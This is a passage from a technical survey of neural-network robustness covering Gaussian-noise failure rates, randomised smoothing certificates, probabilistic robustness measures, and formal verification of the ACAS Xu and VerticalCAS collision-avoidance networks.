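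One of their examples is again a picture of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that label were flat, it would be 0.246 from the image, and an attack aimed at the label succeeded at a distance of 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri" at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would cross it, so it must be curved unless the network labels that many of them "indri". The formula seems to predict typical distances well, but not the distance to the nearest failure of a particular image.

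Ford and colleagues' result for the noisy copies themselves holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1−μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as this limit allows. Five networks came close to the limit, so errors could not have been much farther from their noisy images unless the error rate in noise were lower.

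Because of the same link, testing a network in Gaussian noise is a quick way to check for gradient masking, and it requires no gradients. Several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden their gradients did no better in this noise than an undefended network. The test can also wrongly suggest masking, as it would for an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small, deliberately chosen changes better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

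### Why random search misses nearby failures

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, ask how likely a random search is to find a failure that is known to exist. They put a flat boundary at distance d from an input and draw perturbations evenly from a ball of radius r around it. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

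$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, it is about 1 in 10 million. For a ball five times as wide it is about 3 in 10²⁸.

They then tested networks on images for which an attack had already found an adversarial perturbation. For each image they drew 2,000 random perturbations and recorded whether any changed the label.

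| Longest random perturbation, compared with the adversarial one | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.36% | not tested |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 5.1% | not tested |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 36.07% | 2.5% |

Random perturbations twice as long as the adversarial one missed more than 99% of the vulnerable images. But the measured success rates are still far higher than a flat boundary allows. With a chance of 1 in 10 million per draw, 2,000 draws should succeed on about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on 40%. The attack may explain part of the gap, since it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If its distances were about 60% too long, a flat boundary would produce roughly the measured rate. Curved boundaries could explain the rest, and they are probably needed to explain the ImageNet results.

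The theorem is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 1% of noisy copies crossed the boundary in any number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the perturbation, whereas Gaussian noise of fixed σ gets longer as dimensions are added. If r grows as σ√n, their bound approaches ½e^(−d²/2σ²), which does not depend on n.

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods which certify robustness by adding noise may need exponentially many samples. This holds for a method that searches for failures using noise only a few times longer than the distance to them, but it does not seem to hold for randomised smoothing, the best-known noise-based certification method, which uses much longer noise and does not search for failures.

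### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same within some distance. Their procedure

1. adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to the image many times,
2. runs the original classifier on every noisy copy,
3. takes the most frequent label as the answer,
4. computes a lower bound p on the probability that a fresh noisy copy would get this label, and
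5. if p is above one half, certifies the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

R is a certified radius, meaning that no perturbation smaller than R can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. If the runner-up class's probability is known to be at most q, a more general formula gives R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

The proof starts from the fact that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about the original classifier is that it gives the winning label to at least a share p of the old cloud. To do the most harm to the new cloud, it would have to put its other labels as far as possible in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). In that case the winning label's share of the new cloud is

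$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and it stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the formula of Ford and colleagues with p in place of 1 − μ. Their version was an estimate that depended on the boundary being flat. The result of Cohen and colleagues holds for any network, because a flat boundary is the worst case. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

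The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the original classifier misclassifies a thin region 0.01 away from an image. An attacker can reach that region easily, but few noisy copies land in it, so it hardly affects the vote. Smoothing also limits the Lipschitz constant without multiplying layer bounds. As Cohen and colleagues note, other researchers later proved that Φ⁻¹(p), computed with the exact probability, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input change. The certified radius is thus a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as it was for the toy networks.

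With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length spread evenly over every colour value moves each by 0.003, or about three-quarters of one brightness step. If the change is concentrated on 100 colour values, it can move each by about 30 steps. In a CIFAR-10 image, an evenly spread change of the same length moves each value by about five steps. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in L∞ allows an L2 length of up to 6.1, so this radius is far too small to cover it.

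No one can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the bound p comes from sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to bound its probability, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Establishing p = 0.99 at that confidence requires roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to receive the guessed label. Even if all of them do, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

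Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting its class without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the procedure abstain, even inside the certified radius, by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

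Cohen and colleagues published the original ImageNet results in 2019, when no other certified defence had worked on that dataset. They smoothed a ResNet-50 network and tested it on 500 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the method classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best noise scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
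| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but hides more of the image, so ordinary accuracy falls. The original classifier also has to train on noisy images, because ordinary training sets don't contain images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues present the method as attractive because it replaces the hard problem of withstanding every small change with the familiar problem of classifying noisy images well.

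Classifying noisy images accurately is still difficult, even for networks trained on them. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.15, and it was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. Sutton and colleagues likewise report that training with large noise greatly reduced their networks' accuracy and made them only slightly harder to attack. Those networks did not take a vote over noisy copies of each image, as smoothing does, so the result doesn't measure what smoothing achieves.

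### The probability of failure

Some systems face only accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise. For these, the share of noisy copies classified correctly may be the quantity of interest in its own right. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at an input x with correct label y is

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where D is the stated distribution of the perturbations.

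Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for such settings, because a failure at an input that practically never occurs may be acceptable. They also consider local robustness too weak, as it covers only the inputs that someone has chosen to test. Their own definition covers the whole input distribution. Draw two inputs x and x′ from it at random. If they are at most ε apart, the outputs must satisfy a Lipschitz condition with probability at least 1 − η:

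$$\Pr\big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\|x'-x\|\ \big|\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\eta.$$

The tester chooses the slope k and the tolerated failure rate η. Like the local robustness of Fukuda and colleagues, this definition does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. It is also awkward to apply to photographs, since two photographs drawn at random are almost never within a small distance of each other.

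*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) computes the probability that a realistic disturbance changes a particular prediction. In one of its examples, an insurer rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The perturbation model can differ from one input to the next, so it can reflect how accurate each measurement is.

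They also argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot replace this probability. Suppose a fog forecast changes if the temperature reading shifts by 1 degree or the humidity reading shifts by 3 points in a particular direction. The nearest failure is the temperature shift. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees for temperature and 5 points for humidity, the temperature error will practically never be large enough to change the forecast, while the humidity error will change it about 27% of the time.

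Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, because it relies on random sampling. For an image, the harder part is probably writing down a realistic distribution for 150,528 values that change together when, say, rain falls on the lens. Drawing enough samples is probably easier, since the error of a sampled probability doesn't grow with dimension, and Cohen and colleagues sampled noise in ImageNet photographs.

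If a network fails on one noisy input in a million, a tester needs about 100 million samples to estimate that rate to within 10% by direct sampling. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more samples where failures are likely and giving each of those samples a smaller weight.

For example, let a flat boundary lie 5σ from an image, so that the true failure rate is 2.9 in 10 million. Direct sampling needs about 350 million draws for an accuracy of 10%. Suppose the tester instead centres the noise on the boundary, so that half of the draws fail. A draw that has moved t standard deviations towards the boundary gets the weight

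$$e^{-5t+12.5},$$

which is how much more probable that draw was under the original noise than under the shifted noise. The average of these weights, counting successes as zero, is the original failure rate, and about 570 draws estimate it to within 10%.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the shifted noise rarely reaches a second region of failures, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error. Mangal and colleagues therefore propose finding the regions first and then sampling inside them. The program-analysis technique they use to find the regions may include inputs that don't fail, but it never leaves out one that does. They describe the algorithm but report no experiments. Cohen and colleagues mention another statistical technique, by Webb and colleagues (2019), that needs fewer samples than direct counting, but they did not adopt it because it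 seemed to lack formal guarantees.

Networks can also be trained for probabilistic robustness. According to Olivier and Raj's *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (2023), Robey and colleagues (2022) train networks to withstand most perturbations drawn uniformly from the allowed set, rather than all of them. They found that probabilistic and adversarial robustness are largely uncorrelated. Ford and colleagues observed a close link, but the size of the noise may explain the difference. Uniform noise within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has a standard deviation of only 0.018 per value. It would cross a flat boundary 0.1 away less than once in 10 million draws, so nearly every network would score close to 100%, even if an attacker could easily defeat it.

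### Robustness curves

Ranking models by their probability of failure at one noise level may give the reverse order at another, just as ranking them by robust accuracy may at another budget. Levene and Harris therefore plot the relative error against the noise level σ. For each σ, they add noise to the test data many times and find the mean squared error that 95% of the runs stay below. They divide this by the error without noise, so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. For classifiers, the error compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer. They scale the noise to each input feature's spread, so at σ = 1 the noise is as large as the ordinary variation in the data.

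The curves are S-shaped, and a standard growth function (the Gompertz function) fits them closely. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

$$\exp\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big),$$

where b sets the steepness and c the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The authors also mark a "knee", before which the error grows roughly linearly. For the classifiers they suggest treating the knee as the limit of tolerable noise. That seems lenient for the MNIST network, whose error at the knee (σ = 0.19) was already 2.8 times its starting value.

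Each rescaled curve has a robustness index, which is the average share of the noise range over which it lies below each of the others. The table shows the results when noise affects every numeric feature.

| Data | Noise at which the error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
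| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two columns put the networks in nearly opposite order. The index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level, because rescaling removes each curve's height. The index describes when the error rises relative to its own maximum, but a user would normally want to know how large the error becomes. Dividing by the starting error penalises accurate networks, because a very small error doubles easily. The unscaled curves show how large the error becomes and are more informative than the index.

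### How many perturbations succeed

Olivier and Raj point out that reducing the probability of failure may not improve worst-case robustness. If a defence removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image, its robust accuracy would still be zero, because an attacker needs only one. Counting the remaining perturbations by random sampling is impractical because they fill too small a part of the allowed set. Olivier and Raj instead restrict the attacker to a random part of the set and measure how large that part must be before an attack succeeds. They call this measure adversarial sparsity.

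For L2 perturbations, the sparsity measurement starts from a random direction and limits a PGD attack to perturbations within a set angle of it. A binary search finds the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds, and the sparsity is the average of these angles over 100 directions. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had a sparsity of 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees. Adversarially trained networks had sparsities between 0.51 and 0.59 radians, or about 30 to 34 degrees, on the images where they could still be fooled.

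If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, this angle is arcsin(d/ε), because a random direction in high dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction toward the boundary. A sparsity of 0.18 then corresponds to a boundary 0.09 away. For a flat boundary, sparsity therefore gives the same information as the minimal perturbation distance. It adds information when errors form scattered pockets, which can be close to the input but hard to hit.

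For L∞ perturbations, the attack starts from random noise that moves every colour value up or down by the full budget. The sparsity is the number of randomly selected values, out of 3,072, that the attacker must be able to reset.

| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy | Values the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 57 |
| The same with JPEG compression of the input | 0% | 81 |
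| ResNet-18 trained on pictures patched together from several images | 0% | 105 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 47% | 277 |
| Larger adversarially trained network | 66% | 202 |

Robust accuracy does not distinguish the first three networks, but sparsity does. Strong attacks broke JPEG compression as a defence years ago, yet it apparently still removes some of the perturbations under this norm, though it removed none in L2. In the last two rows, the more accurate network appears easier to fool. Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on images where an attack can succeed. They suggest that better training makes the nearly robust images fully robust, which removes them from the average and leaves the most vulnerable ones.

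Sparsity depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack can only lower it. This is also the main weakness of measured robust accuracy. An attacker with full access to the network also gains little from thousands of successful perturbations instead of one. The number of successful perturbations matters more when the attacker controls only part of the input, such as a sticker in one corner of the picture.

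### Choosing between a probability and a radius

A failure probability applies only to the kind of noise it assumes. Ford and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise and tested it on images with severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of them correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the publicly released copies, which had also gone through JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets, yet a failure probability computed for the first would have been far too low for the second.

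Robustness to small worst-case changes does not guarantee robustness to everyday conditions. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, while an ordinary one was 85% accurate. Such a change is far larger than those normally covered by a certified radius or a robust accuracy score, so neither measure would have revealed the loss.

Where the noise is well understood, a worst-case requirement can reject a system for failures that would hardly ever occur. If a camera's sensor noise has σ = 0.01 and a flat decision boundary lies 0.06 from a typical image, the network fails on about one frame in a billion, which is less than once a year for continuous video at 30 frames a second. A rule requiring an L2 radius of 0.5 would still reject it. If the boundary were at 0.0475 instead, the network would fail on about one frame in a million, or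 once every nine hours. Someone who can alter the image can make either network fail on the first attempt.

These rates assume that the noise is independent from frame to frame. Electronic noise roughly fits that assumption, but dirt on a lens stays in place, so a smear that causes a failure in one frame will probably cause the same failure in the frames that follow.

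## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proving behaviour over whole regions of input

A certified radius or a failure probability describes a network's behaviour near a single input. If the network takes only a few physical quantities as input, formal verification can try to prove mathematically that its output is acceptable at every distance, angle and speed within given ranges. One of the standard test cases is ACAS Xu, a system that issues turning instructions to an unmanned aircraft to avoid another aircraft.

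ACAS Xu first relied on a lookup table that listed the right manoeuvre for each situation. The table took up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
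- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two more quantities, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values), determine which of 45 networks to use. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier usually chooses the class with the highest. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

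Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also produces an advisory for every input between the tested ones, and no number of tests can rule out a wrong one.

### A safety property as a box of inputs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Each property consists of a region of inputs, usually a box with a range for each input, and a condition on the scores. The third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

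- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. To prove this, a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input x in the box B with

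$$f_{\text{clear}}(x)\le f_j(x)\quad\text{for every other advisory } j.$$

If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the property holds everywhere in the box.

### Searching the linear pieces

Bastani and colleagues used linear programming to search only the linear piece around each image, where each ReLU unit stays on (passing its input through) or stays off (returning zero). A proof for a whole box must cover every piece that the box touches. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although no input produces most of them. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

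Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids going through the patterns one by one. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming, by treating the input and the output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may disagree for a while. The algorithm

1. gives every variable a starting value,
2. repairs any value that lies outside its allowed range,
3. repairs any unit whose output does not match its input, and
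4. splits the problem into two cases, "on" and "off", for any unit that it has had to repair five times.

As it runs, Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable. If a unit's input can no longer be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input x and two hidden units:

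$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The output equals |x|. The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but its equations give that result only when x is not negative. Suppose we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | First unit: input, output | Second unit: input, output | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
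| Raise y to its minimum | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the outputs add up to y | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the first unit's input to its output | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match x to the first unit's input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the second unit's input to x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Everything in the last row is consistent, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without splitting.

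Proving that an output is impossible can require splitting the problem into cases. Suppose x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and we ask whether y can reach 0.5. Each time the algorithm repairs one unit, it breaks the other, so it splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x is not negative, the second unit returns zero, and y equals x, which is at most 0.4. If it is off, y equals −x, which is also at most 0.4. Neither case has a solution, which proves that y stays below 0.5.

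### Ten properties, one known fault

On eight simple ACAS Xu queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver tested, Gurobi, solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The ten safety properties took much longer. The times below cover only the cases that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
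| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Held | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | Held | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
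| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address this. The 35 failures of property 2 came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. After a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers learned that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property had been too strict.

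A property that holds may also guarantee less than its wording suggests. In the third property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out a clearly wrong advisory but does not show that the aircraft avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move.

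The Reluplex paper also reports tests of local robustness at five inputs of one network, with L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. At the first input, Reluplex found an adversarial example for a budget of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in about ten minutes that none exists for 0.025. The smallest perturbation that changes the advisory there is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05. At the fifth input, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for every budget tested. That proof took 6 seconds for a budget of 0.01 and about four hours, more than 2,000 times as long, for a budget of 0.1.

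### Faster proofs from bounds

Later verifiers start by computing limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. The simplest method passes a range of values through each layer. For the small network with x between −0.4 and 0.4, each unit returns between 0 and 0.4, so their sum is at most 0.8. This limit is correct but too loose to rule out 0.5, because the calculation does not account for the two units never being on together.

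Linear bounds keep track of this by expressing each limit in terms of x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the bounds for a ReLU unit whose input h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

$$\alpha h\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(h)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example, the bound is 0.5x + 0.2 for the first unit and −0.5x + 0.2 for the second. These bounds add up to 0.4 for every x, which proves the property without any split.

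The bounds are exact here only because the network is simple. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves build up from layer to layer. If the bounds become too loose to decide a property, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the box or one of the units into two cases, computes tighter bounds for each, and splits again only the cases it still can't decide. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes even the simple ranges tight enough, since each half then has a limit of 0.4. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many cases at once, and a verifier can also adjust each α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

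The effect on ACAS Xu has been large. Three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The 186 cases include the five that Reluplex had left open in 2017, though the new tools had much better hardware. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139, so most of the proofs needed more than bounds alone.

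### Which networks can verifiers handle?

The competition covers many other networks. The table shows how many cases the best tool settled, by proof or counterexample, for five of the competition's benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
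| Image generators joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The tools settled nearly all the cases for the image generators, even though these are the largest networks in the table, probably in part because a box with five inputs is easy to divide. The CIFAR-100 figure understates what verifiers can do on typical images, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that a basic linear-bound method could verify.

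The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. But almost a third of the cases involved text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, appeared in just 18 cases, and some of those allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had two or three layers, because larger ones are too difficult to verify.

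Ladner and colleagues also describe six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. For one CIFAR-10 network and an L∞ budget of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of the test images robust and left another 14.33% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. The undecided images took about 400 hours of computing. At the usual budget of 8/255, the highest proven accuracy among these networks was 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that the best RobustBench network scored under attack. Because the networks are different, this gap reflects both the difficulty of proving robustness and the accuracy lost by training for proofs.

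The time a proof takes does not measure a network's robustness. One benchmark in the competition uses networks that were rewritten to be harder to verify but still compute exactly the same function.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 94 such cases, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Rounding in computer arithmetic can invalidate a proof, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against it gave no guarantee.

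### Regions chosen from the data

The ACAS Xu properties came from people who knew what the system should do in each situation. For many networks nobody has such a list, and a verifier needs some other way to choose regions. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, derive them from labelled data. Their method

1. groups the inputs by distance into as many clusters as there are labels,
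2. divides any cluster with mixed labels into as many clusters as it has labels,
3. repeats this until every cluster has a single label, and
4. uses Reluplex to check whether the network gives that label throughout the region around each cluster.

The last step checks robustness against each wrong label separately, which Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. For instance, a network that reads traffic lights may tolerably mistake green for yellow, but not green for red or red for green. A region can be provably free of the dangerous mistakes even if it contains the tolerable one. On MNIST and ACAS Xu, the method found several regions that were safe against every wrong label, some that were safe only against particular ones, and some adversarial examples.

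Each proven region lies at a known location within the network's operating region. The method assumes that every input in the region should have the cluster's label, which may be false near the edge, where there are few data points. It also leaves the space between clusters unchecked, so it cannot show how much of the input range is safe.

### Measuring the unsafe share

When a property fails somewhere in a box, a natural next question is how much of the box is unsafe. The unsafe share is

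$$\frac{\text{volume}\{x\in B:\ \text{the property fails at } x\}}{\text{volume}(B)}.$$

Branch and bound can give lower and upper limits on the share of inputs that produce unsafe outputs. Suppose the network computes |x| for x from −1 to 1, and an output of 0.9 or more is unsafe. The true unsafe share is then 10%. If we cut the range into pieces of width 0.25, bounds on the output prove the middle six safe but cannot settle the two outer ones, so the unsafe share is between 0% and 25%. Halving the unsettled pieces twice narrows this to between 6.25% and 12.5%.

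The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a five-input box gives 32 smaller boxes, and doing so four times gives about a million. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every side just once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Random sampling avoids this growth. If about 6,900 points drawn uniformly at random from the box are all safe, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is unsafe, however many inputs the network has. Like the sampling behind a smoothed classifier's certificate, this method has a small chance of error, and it does not locate any unsafe part of the box.

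A network that is safe in 99.9% of its input range by volume may still give the wrong advisory in an important group of encounters. For ACAS Xu, the full range in the seventh property covers distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. A box that covers a quarter of each of these five ranges has 0.25⁵ of the total volume, or just under 0.1%. The unsafe 0.1% could therefore include every encounter within 2.9 miles in which both aircraft are fast, the intruder is within 45 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is within 45 degrees of directly opposite.

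The box in the third property is far smaller, covering about one part in 40 million of the full range. If a network output "clear of conflict" everywhere in that box, the safe share would still be 99.9999975%.

The same 0.1% could instead form a thin layer if, for example, the network failed only at distances between 10,000 and 10,061 feet. Every intruder approaching from farther away would pass through this layer, so nearly every close encounter would include a failure. At a closing speed of 610 feet per second, each failure would last a tenth of a second.

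How often a network fails in use depends on how often its inputs fall in the unsafe part. If U is the unsafe part and p is the probability density of the inputs that occur in operation, the failure rate is

$$\int_U p(x)\,dx.$$

The failure rate in operation equals the unsafe share of the input range only if all inputs in the range are equally likely. An unsafe part that makes up 0.1% of the range could contain 5% of the inputs the network receives in operation, or none of them. A useful report would therefore give the unsafe part's location and volume, and estimate how often the system enters it.

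### Images and text have no simple boxes

ACAS Xu suits verification because each input is a physical quantity and engineers can say what the right advisory is. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate a sentence correctly, which is the reason for using deep learning. For such tasks, a verifier can prove only selected properties, such as robustness to small changes.

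Even a simple physical change to an image is hard to describe as a box of pixel values. One competition benchmark considers a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The box allows each pixel any value between the lowest and highest it takes during the movement. It contains every image the movement produces, but also many it cannot produce, because the pixels can vary independently. A larger movement would make the box much wider and a proof less likely. The image-generator benchmark avoids this problem by defining the box over the generator's five inputs, but the proof then covers only images the generator can produce.

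Text has no natural range between one word and another, so the competition's text benchmark uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent sentences. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, computed a 30-number embedding for every version, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that computes the embeddings. It also doesn't apply outside the box, where the embedding of a paraphrase the designers did not think of may fall.

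## The VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system: how much of a declared operating domain has been tested

The ACAS Xu proofs covered only the situations for which engineers had written a property. An aviation authority also wants evidence about every other situation the system should handle. The developer declares all the situations it should handle in the operational design domain (ODD). Coverage is measured by dividing this domain into cells and finding the share that tests have reached. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) computed this share for VerticalCAS in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. VerticalCAS advises pilots on their rate of climb or descent, whereas ACAS Xu tells an aircraft to turn.

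### What EASA expects

Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the domain at two levels in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines those conditions for the machine-learning component, in enough detail to guide the choice of training and test data. For a camera that helps pilots to land, the operational domain might specify daylight approaches, and the ODD might give ranges for visibility, distance to the runway and the height of the sun.

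EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not say what level is necessary. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in a thousand takes place in fog, a representative set of 1,000 images has about one foggy image, which is too few to test fog properly. A set with enough foggy images would overstate how often fog occurs. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of inputs into boxes and counting the data points in each. It adds that reliable information about how often each condition occurs is hard to get, so experts have to judge case by case.

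EASA asks separately for evidence about changes and disturbances, of three kinds:

- The learning algorithm should be stable, so that noise in the training data or a different random start does not produce a very different network.
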